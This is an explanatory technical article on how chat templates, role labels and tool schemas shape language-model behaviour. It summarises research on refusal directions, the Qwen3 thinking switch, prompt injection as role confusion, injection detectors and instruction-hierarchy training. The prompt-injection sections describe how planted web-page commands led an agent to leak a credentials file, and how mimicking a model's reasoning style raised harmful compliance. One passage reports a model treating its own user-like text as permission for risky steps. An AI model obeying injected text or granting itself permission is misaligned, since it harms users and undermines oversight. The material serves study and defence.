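# Chat templates, role tokens and tool schemas as learned conditioning variables in language models

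## How a conversation becomes one stream of tokens

A chat template is the fixed pattern that turns a list of messages into the single sequence of tokens a language model takes as input. Tokens are words, fragments of words or reserved symbols, each with a number in the model's vocabulary. The model, a transformer, repeatedly computes a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far. The sequence therefore has to contain everything the model is to take into account, including who wrote which passage, where a message ends, and which outside programs ("tools") the model can call.

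Models learn what these marks mean during post-training, the supervised and reinforcement training that turns a pretrained text predictor into an assistant. According to *Key Concepts*, the documentation for Alibaba's Qwen models, the base versions, which have not gone through post-training, have not learned the template. Training may also tie more behavior to the format than developers intended. The same request can lead to a refusal, an answer or an action, depending on the text and markers around it. Researchers therefore vary the format and study what changes, and some ask whether a model using tools enters an internal "agentic mode" distinct from its state in ordinary conversation.

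### A weather question without and with a tool

Programmers rarely write the token sequence themselves. They pass a message list to a piece of software, and the template renders it. For a single question the list has one entry:

```json
[{"role": "user", "content": "What is the weather in Tokyo?"}]
```

To let the model look the weather up, the programmer adds a tool schema, a machine-readable description of a tool's name, purpose and arguments. A shortened one might read:

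```json
{"name": "get_current_weather",
 "description": "Current weather for a place",
 "parameters": {"location": "string"}}
```

The table shows, in order, the text that the chat template for Qwen3, a 2025 model family, produces from these inputs with its default settings. It describes the reserved markers in words.

| Piece of the sequence, in order | Without tool | With tool |
|---|---|---|
| Turn-opening marker and the word "system" | – | yes |
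| A heading and a sentence permitting function calls | – | yes |
| The tool schema, between a pair of tags | – | yes |
| Instructions for writing a call: a JSON object between two tool-call tags | – | yes |
| Turn-closing marker | – | yes |
| Turn-opening marker and the word "user" | yes | yes |
| "What is the weather in Tokyo?" | yes | yes |
| Turn-closing marker | yes | yes |
| Turn-opening marker and the word "assistant" | yes | yes |

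Qwen3 has no default system message, so the version without a tool contains no system turn. Adding one tool schema creates a system turn, which includes instructions the programmer didn't write. In research on agents, "scaffold" often means everything in the prompt except the request.

Both versions end with an assistant turn that has been opened but not closed, and generation starts there. The model predicts a token, the software appends it to the sequence, and this repeats until the model produces the marker that closes the turn. The output can only be text if there is no tool, but if there is one, it may begin with the opening tag of a tool call, followed by the function's name and the argument "Tokyo".

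The call has no effect until the surrounding software detects it, runs the function and returns the result as text. Qwen treats tool results as special user messages. Its template opens a new turn under the word "user", places the result between two tool-response tags, closes the turn and opens another for the assistant. The model then reads the whole sequence again, including the temperature the function returned, and writes its answer.

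The turn markers are special tokens, vocabulary entries reserved for structure. The tags around tool calls and results look like ordinary markup, but they can also be single entries. *How to understand the special tokens?*, a Hugging Face forum thread, includes a token list in which the opening tool-call tag is number 151657 and the tag that ends a block of reasoning is number 151668. Neither is flagged as special. The excerpt does not name the model, but Qwen's *Quickstart* uses the same number for the end of reasoning. Some software uses the flag to decide which tokens to hide from readers, but the model learns the function of both kinds of token in training.

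### Five roles in two formats

A role is the labelled source of a stretch of text. Five roles are common in current systems: system, user, assistant, reasoning and tool. Templates mark these roles differently, as a comparison of Qwen3 with Harmony shows. Harmony is the format on which OpenAI trained its open-weight gpt-oss models.

| Role | Qwen3 | Harmony |
|---|---|---|
| System | One system turn | A system message for identity, dates and reasoning effort; a developer message for instructions and function schemas |
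| User | A user turn | A user message |
| Assistant | An assistant turn | An assistant message on the "final" channel |
| Reasoning | A tagged block inside the assistant turn | An assistant message on the "analysis" channel |
| Tool | A tagged block inside a user turn | A message with the tool's name as its role |

OpenAI also uses five roles, but a different set: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. It marks reasoning with a channel, which is another label in the message header, rather than with a role. When instructions conflict, OpenAI ranks the roles in that order, with tool output at the bottom, although models may not track role labels as closely as this ranking requires. Qwen3's format puts a web page fetched by a tool under the same turn label as the person's own request, so only the inner tags distinguish them.

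Templates can also remove text from earlier turns. According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025), Qwen3's template finds the latest user turn that is not a tool result, keeps the model's reasoning after that point and removes any reasoning before it. OpenAI similarly recommends that Harmony users drop old reasoning once the model has given a final answer, but pass it back in during a series of tool calls. A model in the middle of a tool task therefore has its earlier reasoning in context, which it would not have when answering a follow-up question in chat. This difference is easy to miss when comparing chat with agents, because it accompanies tool use but is not part of the schema.

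The same message list can produce quite different token sequences in different models. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model? (2026)* documents several cases. When a conversation has no system message, the Granite-4.2 template opens it with an empty system turn, while the Apertus template inserts a default message with the date of the call. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has no chat template, and its release includes a prompt encoder that builds the sequence instead. Results about "the system prompt" in two models may therefore concern different arrangements of tokens.

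### Conditioning variables

A conditioning variable is a feature of the prompt that changes the distribution of the model's outputs while the request stays the same. Let *q* be the request, and let *A* and *B* be two formats that render it into token sequences. The model builds an output *y* one token at a time, so its probability is a product:

p(y | q, A) = p(y₁ | q, A) · p(y₂ | q, A, y₁) · p(y₃ | q, A, y₁, y₂) · …

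The difference between the formats is a conditioning variable if, for some output *y*,

p(y | q, A) ≠ p(y | q, B).

Read strictly, almost any change qualifies, since an extra space will shift some probability by a tiny amount. Experimenters therefore pick a behaviour *R*, such as refusing, and add up the probabilities of all the outputs that count as *R*. Averaged over *n* requests, the effect of the format is

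Δ = (1/n) Σᵢ [p(R | qᵢ, A) − p(R | qᵢ, B)].

If a model refuses 90 of 100 requests in format *A* and 60 of the same 100 in format *B*, the estimate of Δ is 0.30.

A nonzero Δ is not necessarily a fault. The weather schema should change the output, because it lets the model look up information it would not otherwise have. But the format should ideally make little difference to whether a model helps with a harmful plan. Δ can also be zero even when the format strongly affects individual responses, if as many change in one direction as in the other.

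### A switch built on purpose

Qwen3's developers designed and trained a conditioning variable that controls whether the model writes out a chain of reasoning before its answer ("thinking" mode) or answers directly ("non-thinking" mode). Both modes use the same weights. Users can choose a mode by adding a short text flag to a user or system message. Programmers can also set the template's `enable_thinking` argument to false, which makes the template place an empty reasoning block at the start of the assistant's turn. Because that block is already closed, the model continues with the answer.

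The *Qwen3 Technical Report (2025)* describes how the larger models learned the switch. The team first trained them to reason at length. It then fine-tuned them on examples with full reasoning and examples with an empty reasoning block, each paired with the matching flag. In longer conversations, the team placed several flags at random among the user's messages, and the training responses followed the last one. A later stage of reinforcement learning rewarded the models for following the flags. Smaller models learned the switch by imitating larger ones in both modes.

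The effect depends heavily on the task. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the largest model scored 85.7 with thinking and 40.1 without. On IFEval, which checks whether answers obey explicit instructions such as "use no commas", the scores were 83.4 and 83.2. The two modes also used different sampling settings, which may account for some of the difference, but a 45-point gap in mathematics is hard to explain by sampling.

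*When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) made a tighter comparison by running five Qwen3 models on IFEval's 541 prompts with and without thinking. The weights, prompts and decoding method stayed the same, and only the template's signal changed. Thinking lowered the share of prompts with every instruction satisfied by 0.55 to 3.52 percentage points. Although these average changes were small, between 10 and 20 percent of prompts switched between pass and fail. In the 8-billion-parameter model, 5.2 percent of prompts passed only with thinking and 6.5 percent passed only without it, a net loss of 1.3 points.

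Thinking helped with instructions that require counting or coordination across the whole answer, and hurt where a single stray character means failure. Senthil Kumar defined these groups after looking at the Qwen3 results, which would normally be a reason to doubt the pattern, but the same split appeared in four models from Hunyuan, a separate family made by Tencent. Answer length explains much of the loss on instructions that require an exact form. That loss shrinks from 8.5 points to around 2 when the answers with and without thinking are of similar length.

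The overall direction of the effect is less certain than the pattern. Senthil Kumar had the models always choose the most probable next token, which Qwen's documentation warns against in thinking mode because it can degrade performance and cause endless repetition. He found that thinking lowered the 32-billion-parameter model's score from 76.2 to 73.9 percent. The *Qwen3 Technical Report*, which used the recommended sampling, reports a gain on the same benchmark, from 83.2 to 85.0. The measured effect of even an intentional switch can therefore change sign with the decoding settings.

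*Nemotron-Cascade (2025)*, which describes another model family with two modes, reports that in early experiments explicit flags switched modes more reliably than template cues such as the empty block. Qwen split the modes into separate models in its July 2025 releases, though the non-thinking version may still reason step by step on complex tasks. Qwen has since returned to the combined design, and *Beyond Correctness (2026)* tests Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.6 models in both modes.

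When the software cuts Qwen3's reasoning short and inserts a sentence about limited time, the model answers from the reasoning it has so far. The Qwen team trained it only on full and empty reasoning blocks, and reports that the ability to answer from partial reasoning emerged from that mixture. This ability is useful, but it also shows that training on some formats determines how the model behaves in formats left out of training.

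### A dependence nobody intended

An invented example makes the problem concrete. Suppose a developer trains a model on 20,000 requests, distributed like this:

| | Chat, no tools | Tool schema present |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 10,000, all refused | none |
| Benign request | none | 10,000, all carried out |

The developer hopes the model will learn "refuse what is harmful", but "refuse what is harmful when no tools are present" and "refuse whenever no tools are present" fit the data equally well. The last rule would make the model useless for conversation. A few thousand benign chat requests with helpful answers would rule it out, but they wouldn't distinguish between the other two rules, which disagree only about harmful requests with tools (the empty cell at the top right).

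These examples alone do not determine which of the two rules the model learns. Training lowers a loss, usually the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the desired response. Both rules predict all 20,000 responses, so both can bring the loss close to zero. Which one the model learns depends on what it learned earlier and on which pattern the network picks up more readily. It may well learn the general rule, because harmfulness is a feature of the request in either format and the model learned a great deal about it in pretraining.

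If the cell is filled with 100 harmful tool requests, each paired with a refusal, a model that follows the conditional rule and gives refusal a probability of 1 percent has a loss of −ln 0.01 ≈ 4.6 on each, or 460 in total. A model that follows the general rule and gives refusal a probability of 99 percent has a total loss of about 1, so training now pushes against the conditional rule.

Real training sets are not this clean, but developers do assemble them by category. Qwen3's last stage of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 tasks, and the team described targets such as preference alignment and agent ability separately. Dividing the work this way can leave some combinations of content and format with few examples. Researchers have found that refusals weaken in several models when tools are present, though this does not by itself establish that gaps in the data are the cause.

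### Counting, reading and intervening

The most direct test is to keep the request the same, change the format and count how often the model complies. These counts show that behaviour depends on the format, and how strongly. They cannot show whether the model no longer recognises the request as harmful or recognises the harm and complies anyway, so researchers also examine the network's internals.

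A transformer keeps a vector, typically thousands of numbers long, for each token position. This vector is called the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds to it, so the vector at a late layer includes the sum of what the earlier layers added. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses h_p^(l)(x) for the residual activation at layer *l* and position *p* for the prompt *x*. The last position of the prompt is of particular interest because the model predicts its first output token from there.

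Two numbers are enough to show the methods. Suppose that at some layer the last position has the following activations, all invented:

- harmless requests: (1, 0) and (1, 2), with mean (1, 1)
- harmful requests: (3, 5) and (5, 5), with mean (4, 5)

The difference of means is d = (4, 5) − (1, 1) = (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, and dividing d by 5 gives the unit direction u = (0.6, 0.8). The same subtraction on real activations from harmful and harmless requests gives a *refusal direction*. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) made the idea prominent, and later researchers have used such directions to measure and alter refusal.

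A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations. In this example, the probe's score is the dot product of an activation with *u*. The harmless requests score 0.6 and 2.2 and the harmful ones 5.8 and 7.0, so a threshold of 3.9, halfway between the two group means, separates them. Researchers often learn a probe's weights by training instead, but the score is computed the same way. If another harmful request has activation (4, 4) in chat and (2, 2) with a tool schema in the prompt, its score drops from 5.6 to 2.8, below the threshold. A probe cannot establish whether the rest of the network uses that signal.

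For that one has to intervene. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation during a run, or subtracts it, and lets the remaining layers continue from the altered vector. Activation patching replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding one from another. Suppose the later layers of this toy model produce a refusal whenever the reading along *u* exceeds 3.9:

| Run | Activation | Reading along u | Output |
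|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | (4, 4) | 5.6 | refusal |
| Tools | (2, 2) | 2.8 | compliance |
| Tools, steered by +d | (5, 6) | 7.8 | refusal |
| Tools, patched from chat | (4, 4) | 5.6 | refusal |
| Chat, steered by −d | (1, 0) | 0.6 | compliance |
| Tools, steered by (−4, 3) | (−2, 5) | 2.8 | compliance |

The last row is a control. The vector (−4, 3) is as long as *d* but at right angles to it, and adding it doesn't change the output, so the effect of *d* does not come from just disturbing the network. In a real model, a random vector of equal length can serve as the control, and Gong and colleagues use one. The steered reading of 7.8 is beyond anything in the original data. Adding half of *d* would have been enough, giving a reading of 5.3, and adding much larger vectors risks producing states that the model never reaches by itself.

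Patching copies the entire activation, so if it changes the behaviour, the state at that layer and position contains enough to cause the change. It doesn't show which part of the state was responsible. Steering tests one chosen direction, whose quality depends on the examples used to compute it. If all the harmful prompts came from chat and all the harmless ones contained tools, the difference of means would mix harmfulness with format. A researcher could then fit the wrong direction for the same reason that a model could learn the wrong rule.

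Changes of format also make patching harder. A tool schema can add hundreds of tokens, so the twentieth position in one prompt no longer corresponds to the twentieth in the other. Comparing the final position of each prompt avoids the worst of this misalignment. The thinking switch is easier to study because the two renderings are nearly identical. Senthil Kumar patched between them at all aligned prompt positions, one layer and one component at a time, before the model had generated anything. For instructions about exact form, at least one patch restored 52 percent of the 156 answers that thinking had spoiled. Where thinking had helped with counting and coordination, patching activations from the thinking run into the non-thinking run restored only 31 percent of 59 answers. The two figures are not fully comparable because the patches ran in opposite directions, but the gap is what one would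 expect if part of the benefit comes from the reasoning the model writes afterwards, which no patch to the prompt can supply.

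## Role labels and writing style as cues to who is speaking

Role labels signal authority as well as structure, but a ranking of roles like OpenAI's works only if the model keeps track of which label applies to which passage. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell argue in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that current models keep track of this poorly. In their measurements, a model's internal representation of a passage depends mostly on the passage's writing style and only slightly on its label.

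### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model obeys as if a trusted source had written it. It usually involves an agent, a model that acts through tools. For example, a user asks for a summary of a web page, and the software fetches the page and places it under the tool label. An attacker has hidden a request in the page to send a private file to an outside address. If the model complies, it gives the attacker's request the authority of the user's. Ye and colleagues cite a May 2026 test in which automated attacks still succeeded 11 percent of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 25 percent of the time against GPT-5.4.

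*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that whether a message is an instruction or data depends on context, so sorting sentences into those two categories would not solve prompt injection. An email that asks for project details is only material to summarize when the user wants a summary of the inbox, but it may call for action if the user has told the assistant to deal with incoming mail. An injection succeeds when the model treats tool content as an instruction that can compete with higher-ranked ones.

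Ye and colleagues describe two ways a model can resist a command in tool output. In role perception, the model identifies the command as coming from a tool and therefore having no authority, which should work for any wording. In attack memorization, it matches the command to attacks from its training, which may fail when an attacker rephrases. Counting how often a model obeys does not distinguish the two, so the researchers examined the activations.

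### A probe that can learn only the label

Real conversations are poor training data for a probe meant to identify roles. User turns are mostly questions and requests, while reasoning blocks are mostly working notes. A classifier could tell the two apart by style alone and reach high accuracy without learning anything about the labels.

The same difficulty affects *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026), which compares 300 instruction texts with 300 user texts at five layers of Llama 3.1 8B. It reports that the two groups partly separate in the middle layers but less so towards the output. The groups contain different texts, so the distance between them may reflect subject and wording as much as source.

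To hold the text constant across roles, Ye and colleagues took 250 passages of non-conversational text from two large pretraining collections for each model and wrapped every passage in each of the five role labels in turn. This gave 1,250 sequences and about 1.28 million tokens. Because each passage occurs once under every label, a classifier cannot use its content to guess the role.

Position could still have revealed the role, because in many templates the assistant's reply follows a reasoning block and so starts later in the sequence. The researchers removed this difference by putting random filler into that block and matching filler at the start of the other sequences. They also discarded the activations of the label tokens and kept only those of the passage.

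The probe is a multinomial logistic regression. It has a weight vector *w* and a constant *b* for each role, and it converts the activation *h* of a token into one probability per role:

P(role r | h) = exp(w_r · h + b_r) / Σ_s exp(w_s · h + b_s)

The probabilities are called Userness, Toolness, Assistantness, Systemness and, for reasoning, CoTness (after "chain of thought"). A CoTness of 85 percent means that the activation resembles those from text under the reasoning label in the probe's training data. Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it accurately classified new neutral text and identified the roles in real conversations, though its training data contained none.

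### One conversation under three sets of labels

The first test used a short conversation about growing tomatoes, with two user questions and gpt-oss-20b's reasoning and answer to each. Ye and colleagues passed it through the model three times: with the correct labels, with no labels, and with the entire conversation inside a single user turn. The table gives each kind of text's average score for its original role.

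| Text | Score | Correct labels | No labels | All under the user label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning-style | CoTness | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User-style | Userness | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant-style | Assistantness | 96% | 92% | 92% |

The scores barely change. In the last condition, the reasoning-style text is labelled as user text but averages only 2 percent Userness. The probe had learned only the effect of labels, so if it responds to text without labels, the style of that text must push the activations in a similar direction. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion, where text that imitates a role acquires the internal representation of that role, and with it some of the role's authority.

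The 85 percent figure may not carry over to reasoning text in other models, because gpt-oss-20b suits the method unusually well. A linear probe can distinguish roles only if the model represents them in linearly separable ways. Ye and colleagues found strong separation between user and assistant in every model they tested, but separation of reasoning was less common.

Position matters too, at least for system text. In another experiment with gpt-oss-20b, the researchers removed the labels from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns and inserted the model's standard system message, correctly labelled, about 100 tokens in. Systemness approached 100 percent for the unlabelled text at the beginning and fell steadily with distance from the start. The system message scored about 5 percent. This may help explain why models often behave the same when experimenters swap instructions between the system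 and user roles.

The scores also partly predicted what the model did next. On 160 prompts in which the system and the user gave conflicting instructions, the ratio of Systemness to Userness predicted which instruction the model would follow with an area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) of 0.74. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance. Token count alone reached 0.59.

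### User-style text under a tool label

Agents face a different mismatch when text that reads like a user's request arrives under the tool label. Ye and colleagues reproduced this in four models, using 200 conversations built from real user messages. They measured the user-style text under its correct label, then again with everything wrapped in the tool label.

| Model | Userness, user label | Userness, tool label | Fall in points | Toolness, user label | Toolness, tool label |
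|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 12.1 | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 3.0 | 3.8% | 10.1% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 9.4 | 5.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 7.9 | 4.1% | 19.5% |

Under the tool label, the Userness of user-style text falls by only 3 to 12 points. It would be close to zero if the label alone determined it. Relabelling has even less effect on assistant-style text in three of the four models, where Assistantness stays at 85 to 98 percent under the tool label.

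The label still has some effect in every model. Toolness rises by between 6 and 15 points, and in Qwen3-30B-A3B it reaches almost a fifth of the total. Near 0 or 100 percent, a small change in percentage can also mean a large change in odds. In gpt-oss-20b the odds in favour of "user" drop from about 330 to 1 to about 7 to 1, although these are averages over many tokens and some tokens may have moved far more than others. Across the layers of the four models, text without labels often scored between the correctly and the wrongly labelled versions. Ye and colleagues describe the label as a weak offset added to a dominant style signal, which fits the table well.

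### Role confusion and leaked data

To connect the scores with behaviour, the researchers gave an agent running on gpt-oss-20b a workspace with a file of simulated credentials and asked it to summarise a web page. Each page contained the same command to send the file to an outside server, but the surrounding text came in 212 versions, which made different claims about the command's source or none at all. Over 1,000 attempts, the agent leaked the file 2 percent of the time in the lowest Userness band and 70 percent of the time in the highest.

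Some versions openly attributed the command to the user, and they might simply have been better attacks. Ye and colleagues checked this with a regression that included both Userness and the claimed source:

log-odds of success = −2.16 + 6.01 × Userness + 0.84 (if the text claims a user source) − 0.64 (if it claims a tool source)

When the claimed source is the assistant, the baseline in this model, the predicted success rate rises from 17 to 70 percent as Userness rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Userness therefore helps predict success even when the claimed source is fixed. At a Userness of 0.5, the prediction still depends on the claimed source, with a rate of 84 percent for a claimed user source and 55 percent for a claimed tool source. The probe therefore captures only part of what makes one version more effective than another.

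The researchers changed the text around the command and did not alter the activations directly, so a framing could raise Userness but increase compliance by some other route. Adding a "user" direction to the activations while leaving the text alone would be a stronger test of the causal claim. The choice of model also limits how far the 70 percent figure generalizes to other agents. In a separate experiment, Ye and colleagues tried ordinary injections on six OpenAI models. Five leaked the file in 0 to 2 percent of attempts, and gpt-oss-20b leaked it in 26 percent.

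Imitating a model's reasoning style also raised compliance with harmful requests. Removing the style but keeping the argument cut the success rate from 61 to 10 percent. Ye and colleagues report that the leading closed models mostly resisted such imitations by mid-2026, and suspect that these models have learned to give less weight to text that resembles their own reasoning. They think this would itself be a safety problem, because a model that gives its reasoning less weight may no longer act on it, which would make the reasoning a worse guide to what the model will do.

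Role confusion can occur without an attacker. The same write-up describes a pattern in which Claude writes assistant text that reads like a user's command, then treats it as a real instruction in later turns. An agent that needs the user's permission before a risky step could in effect give itself that permission.

### Whether the boundary exists in latent space

Ye and colleagues conclude that the boundary between roles "does not exist in latent space" (the space of the model's activation vectors). Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, took the paper as confirmation that models cannot tell privileged text from untrusted input, but the experiments support a weaker conclusion.

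The probes themselves are evidence of a boundary between roles. Ye and colleagues trained them on passages that were identical except for their role labels, and kept only the probes that accurately classified new neutral passages. The probes could not have done this if labels left no trace in the activations. The experiments show that style can overwhelm this trace, as measured by the probes.

A linear probe also cannot rule out that the model stores the label elsewhere too. Suppose an activation has two numbers. The reasoning label adds 2 to both, and a reasoning-like style adds 6 to the first. A probe trained on neutral text might add the two numbers and classify any sum above 2 as reasoning.

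| Style and label | Activation | Sum | Probe's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, user label | (0, 0) | 0 | user |
| Neutral, reasoning label | (2, 2) | 4 | reasoning |
| Reasoning-like, user label | (6, 0) | 6 | reasoning |
| Reasoning-like, reasoning label | (8, 2) | 10 | reasoning |

The probe gets the third row wrong, as the real probes do, even though the second number alone identifies the label in every row. The probe also uses the first number because both were equally informative in the neutral text. A classifier trained on several styles under several labels would be a better test of whether real models contain such a separate signal. If they do, the signal might still be of little practical use, since the later layers may rely mainly on the part that style can shift.

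*Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* suggests that models represent and use at least one boundary between role labels. The researchers placed 150 neutral descriptions under the assistant, user and system labels. In 13 of 25 models, including gpt-oss-20b, the internal state for the assistant version was distinct from those for the other two. When asked who had written a message, gpt-oss-20b answered "you" for 77 percent of the messages under the assistant label and for none of those under the user label.

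At each layer, they then found the eight directions along which the assistant and user versions differed most, and replaced the assistant version's values along those directions with the user version's. In gpt-oss-20b this closed 99 percent of the gap between the two answers. The reverse edit, which gave a user message the assistant's values, closed 60 percent. Editing eight random directions had almost no effect, and the model could still report the last number in the message and multiply two unrelated numbers. The edits also changed which part the model played in a guessing game that included no questions about who had written anything.

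So gpt-oss-20b represents one role boundary, between its own messages and those of others, and acts on it when the style is neutral. The boundary that matters for prompt injection is less distinct. The same researchers found that switching a text's label between user and system made only somewhat more difference than changing one ordinary word in a preceding sentence. Twelve of the 25 models showed no special mark on their own messages. The main tests included neither a tool label nor text whose style contradicted its label, the situation Ye and colleagues studied.

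The two studies also examined different tokens. In the gpt-oss and Qwen3.8 models, the edits to the assistant's mark worked mainly at the tokens that close a message, which Ye and colleagues excluded from their probes. A model could therefore represent each word of a hidden command as user-like and still mark the whole passage as tool output in its closing tokens, where later tokens can attend to it. Nobody has shown this for tool results, but the possibility means that high Userness on the words of a command does not prove that the model has lost track of the source. Labels also retain a small effect, which developers can build on when they use training or changes of architecture to strengthen them.

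### Role probes as detectors

If role confusion precedes a successful attack, a role probe might serve as an alarm. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, October 2026) compared an adapted version of the probe with four other detectors on two open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. The comparison used 2,000 prompts with injections and 1,000 benign prompts for each model. Every prompt was a single user turn containing a task and some external content. A separate language model judged 800 of the attacks successful on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

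| Detector | What it reads | Qwen, successful | Qwen, unsuccessful | Gemma, successful | Gemma, unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role probe | Systemness of the external content | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention Tracker | Shift of attention from the task to the external content | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | State just before the reply, trained to detect an injection in a tool result | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
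| PIShield | State at the last prompt token, trained on clean and injected prompts | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | Attack-related concepts in the activations, partly during the reply | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |

The figures are AUROCs, and they are easy to misread. The value of 0.822 means that a successful attack on Qwen has an 82 percent chance of scoring higher than a benign prompt. The value next to it, 0.631, compares unsuccessful attacks with the same benign prompts. Neither compares successful attacks with unsuccessful ones. Two invented sets of scores show how much this leaves open:

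| | Benign | Successful | Unsuccessful | Successful against benign | Unsuccessful against benign | Successful against unsuccessful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5, 9 | 3, 7 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Case B | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 7, 7 | 5, 5 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Both cases would produce the same pair of figures in Gupta and Tembey's table, but a threshold could separate successful attacks from failed ones only in case B. The pair does show that successful attacks outscore a larger share of benign prompts, on average, than failed attacks do. For the role probe, the difference is 0.190 on Qwen and 0.046 on Gemma, and both 95 percent intervals exclude zero. This is in the same direction as the earlier finding that attacks succeed more often when the injected text resembles a more privileged role.

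Gupta and Tembey's test is not a replication, however, because it measured Systemness inside a user turn, whereas Ye and colleagues measured Userness in tool results. Gupta and Tembey call their version exploratory. If Systemness depends on position in Qwen and Gemma as it does in gpt-oss-20b, differences in the length of the task or the external content could affect the scores. The selection of attacks could also affect them. To make the test harder, Gupta and Tembey replaced some failed attacks (53 for Qwen and 234 for Gemma) with successful versions that claimed more authority. Such wording might raise Systemness whether or not it is why the attack worked. Selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because Gemma has far more replacements and the smaller difference.

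PIShield and J-lens show the opposite pattern on both models, with higher figures for the attacks that failed. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a blatant injection is easy for the model to recognise and so easy to reject, while a subtler one is recognised less strongly and influences the reply more. This fits Ye and colleagues' view that models resist largely by recognising familiar attacks, but differences in wording between the two groups could also explain the pattern, and the data cannot rule this out.

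Gupta and Tembey cite BASIS, a 2026 study by Qin and colleagues, for a direct comparison of successful and failed attacks. Its detector reached an AUROC of 1.000 at identifying whether an injection was present, but the same score reached only 0.707 at predicting which attacks would succeed. A probe that Qin and colleagues trained to predict success averaged 0.953 on that task. Gupta and Tembey report no such figure for the role probe computed only on attacks, so how well it can warn that an attack is about to succeed remains unknown.

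## Training models to follow role labels

Developers have two main ways to make models rely more on role labels. They can train on conversations in which the label determines the right response, or they can change how the label enters the network. Both raise scores on standard tests, though some of that improvement can occur without the model using the label.

### The intended ranking

*The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024) proposed OpenAI's ranking of roles, originally with three levels: system, user and tool. OpenAI added the developer level later. If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should refuse. Willison notes in a blog post on the paper, also titled *The Instruction Hierarchy*, that the proposal does not reject every instruction in untrusted text, because some are harmless. The model is supposed to consider whether a lower-ranked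 instruction supports or conflicts with higher-ranked ones.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the rule as an operation on sets. B₀ contains all possible responses, and Cᵢ contains the responses that satisfy the instructions of role *i*, counting down from the highest rank:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some response satisfies both; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

An invented example with four instructions:

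| Role | Instruction | Compatible with the roles above? | Responses still allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | Answer in English only | – | English |
| Developer | Use at most 50 words | yes | English, up to 50 words |
| User | Answer in French only | no | English, up to 50 words |
| Tool | End with a question | yes | English, up to 50 words, ending with a question |

The last row shows a gap: taken literally, the rule requires the model to follow any tool instruction that no higher-ranked message excludes. A hidden command to send a file is compatible with a request for a summary, since one response can do both. Guo and colleagues describe tool messages as untrusted, but the formula does not include this, so either a higher-ranked message has to forbid the action or the model has to learn separately to treat tool text as data.

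### Conflicts as training examples

Most conversations contain no conflict between roles, so a model can answer them well without tracking which role has authority. Training sets that teach models the hierarchy of roles therefore contain artificial conflicts. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new training dataset teaches AI models which instructions to trust*, the 2024 work used GPT-3.5 Turbo, covered three levels of the hierarchy and relied on language models as judges.

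IH-Challenge, OpenAI's 2026 training set, uses short Python programs instead of the judges. Each task has a high-ranked instruction, such as "output must be valid JSON", an empty slot for a lower-ranked message, and a program that checks the response. An attacker model writes a message for the slot, tests it on the model being trained, and revises it based on whether that model fails, until the attacker stops or runs out of attempts. Reinforcement learning then rewards responses that pass the check. The tasks themselves are easy, so a failure usually means that the model followed the wrong instruction.

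A model could also score well by refusing everything that looks suspicious. To prevent this, some tasks contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure. When Guo and colleagues left these tasks out, average robustness rose slightly, from 0.941 to 0.957, but the score on overrefusal tests fell from 0.950 to 0.831, and helpfulness on safety-related requests fell from 0.773 to 0.613.

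Training on the full set raised GPT-5-Mini's average robustness over 16 benchmarks from 84.1 to 94.1 percent. The retrained model correctly resolved 95 percent of conflicts between system and user messages, up from 84 percent, but its rate for conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 86 percent. Scores in science and mathematics hardly changed. Chat quality fell slightly, with the win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, dropping from 0.71 to 0.66 and a measure of users' style preferences dropping from 0.46 to 0.40. The retrained model is an experimental variant of the deployed GPT-5-Mini.

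Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues (2026) at NVIDIA and UC Berkeley describe a newer training set in *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts*. They distinguish goals, which state what to do, from constraints, which restrict how to do it. They found no conflicts between two goals in IH-Challenge or in NVIDIA's earlier HieraSuite, so they built 9,544. In one, the system message is an instruction to put the user message inside XML tags, and the user message is an instruction to swap upper and lower case in the system message. The right response is the user message, unchanged, inside the tags, and the wrong one is the system message with its case swapped. Code computes both, and preference training makes the right response more probable relative to the wrong one.

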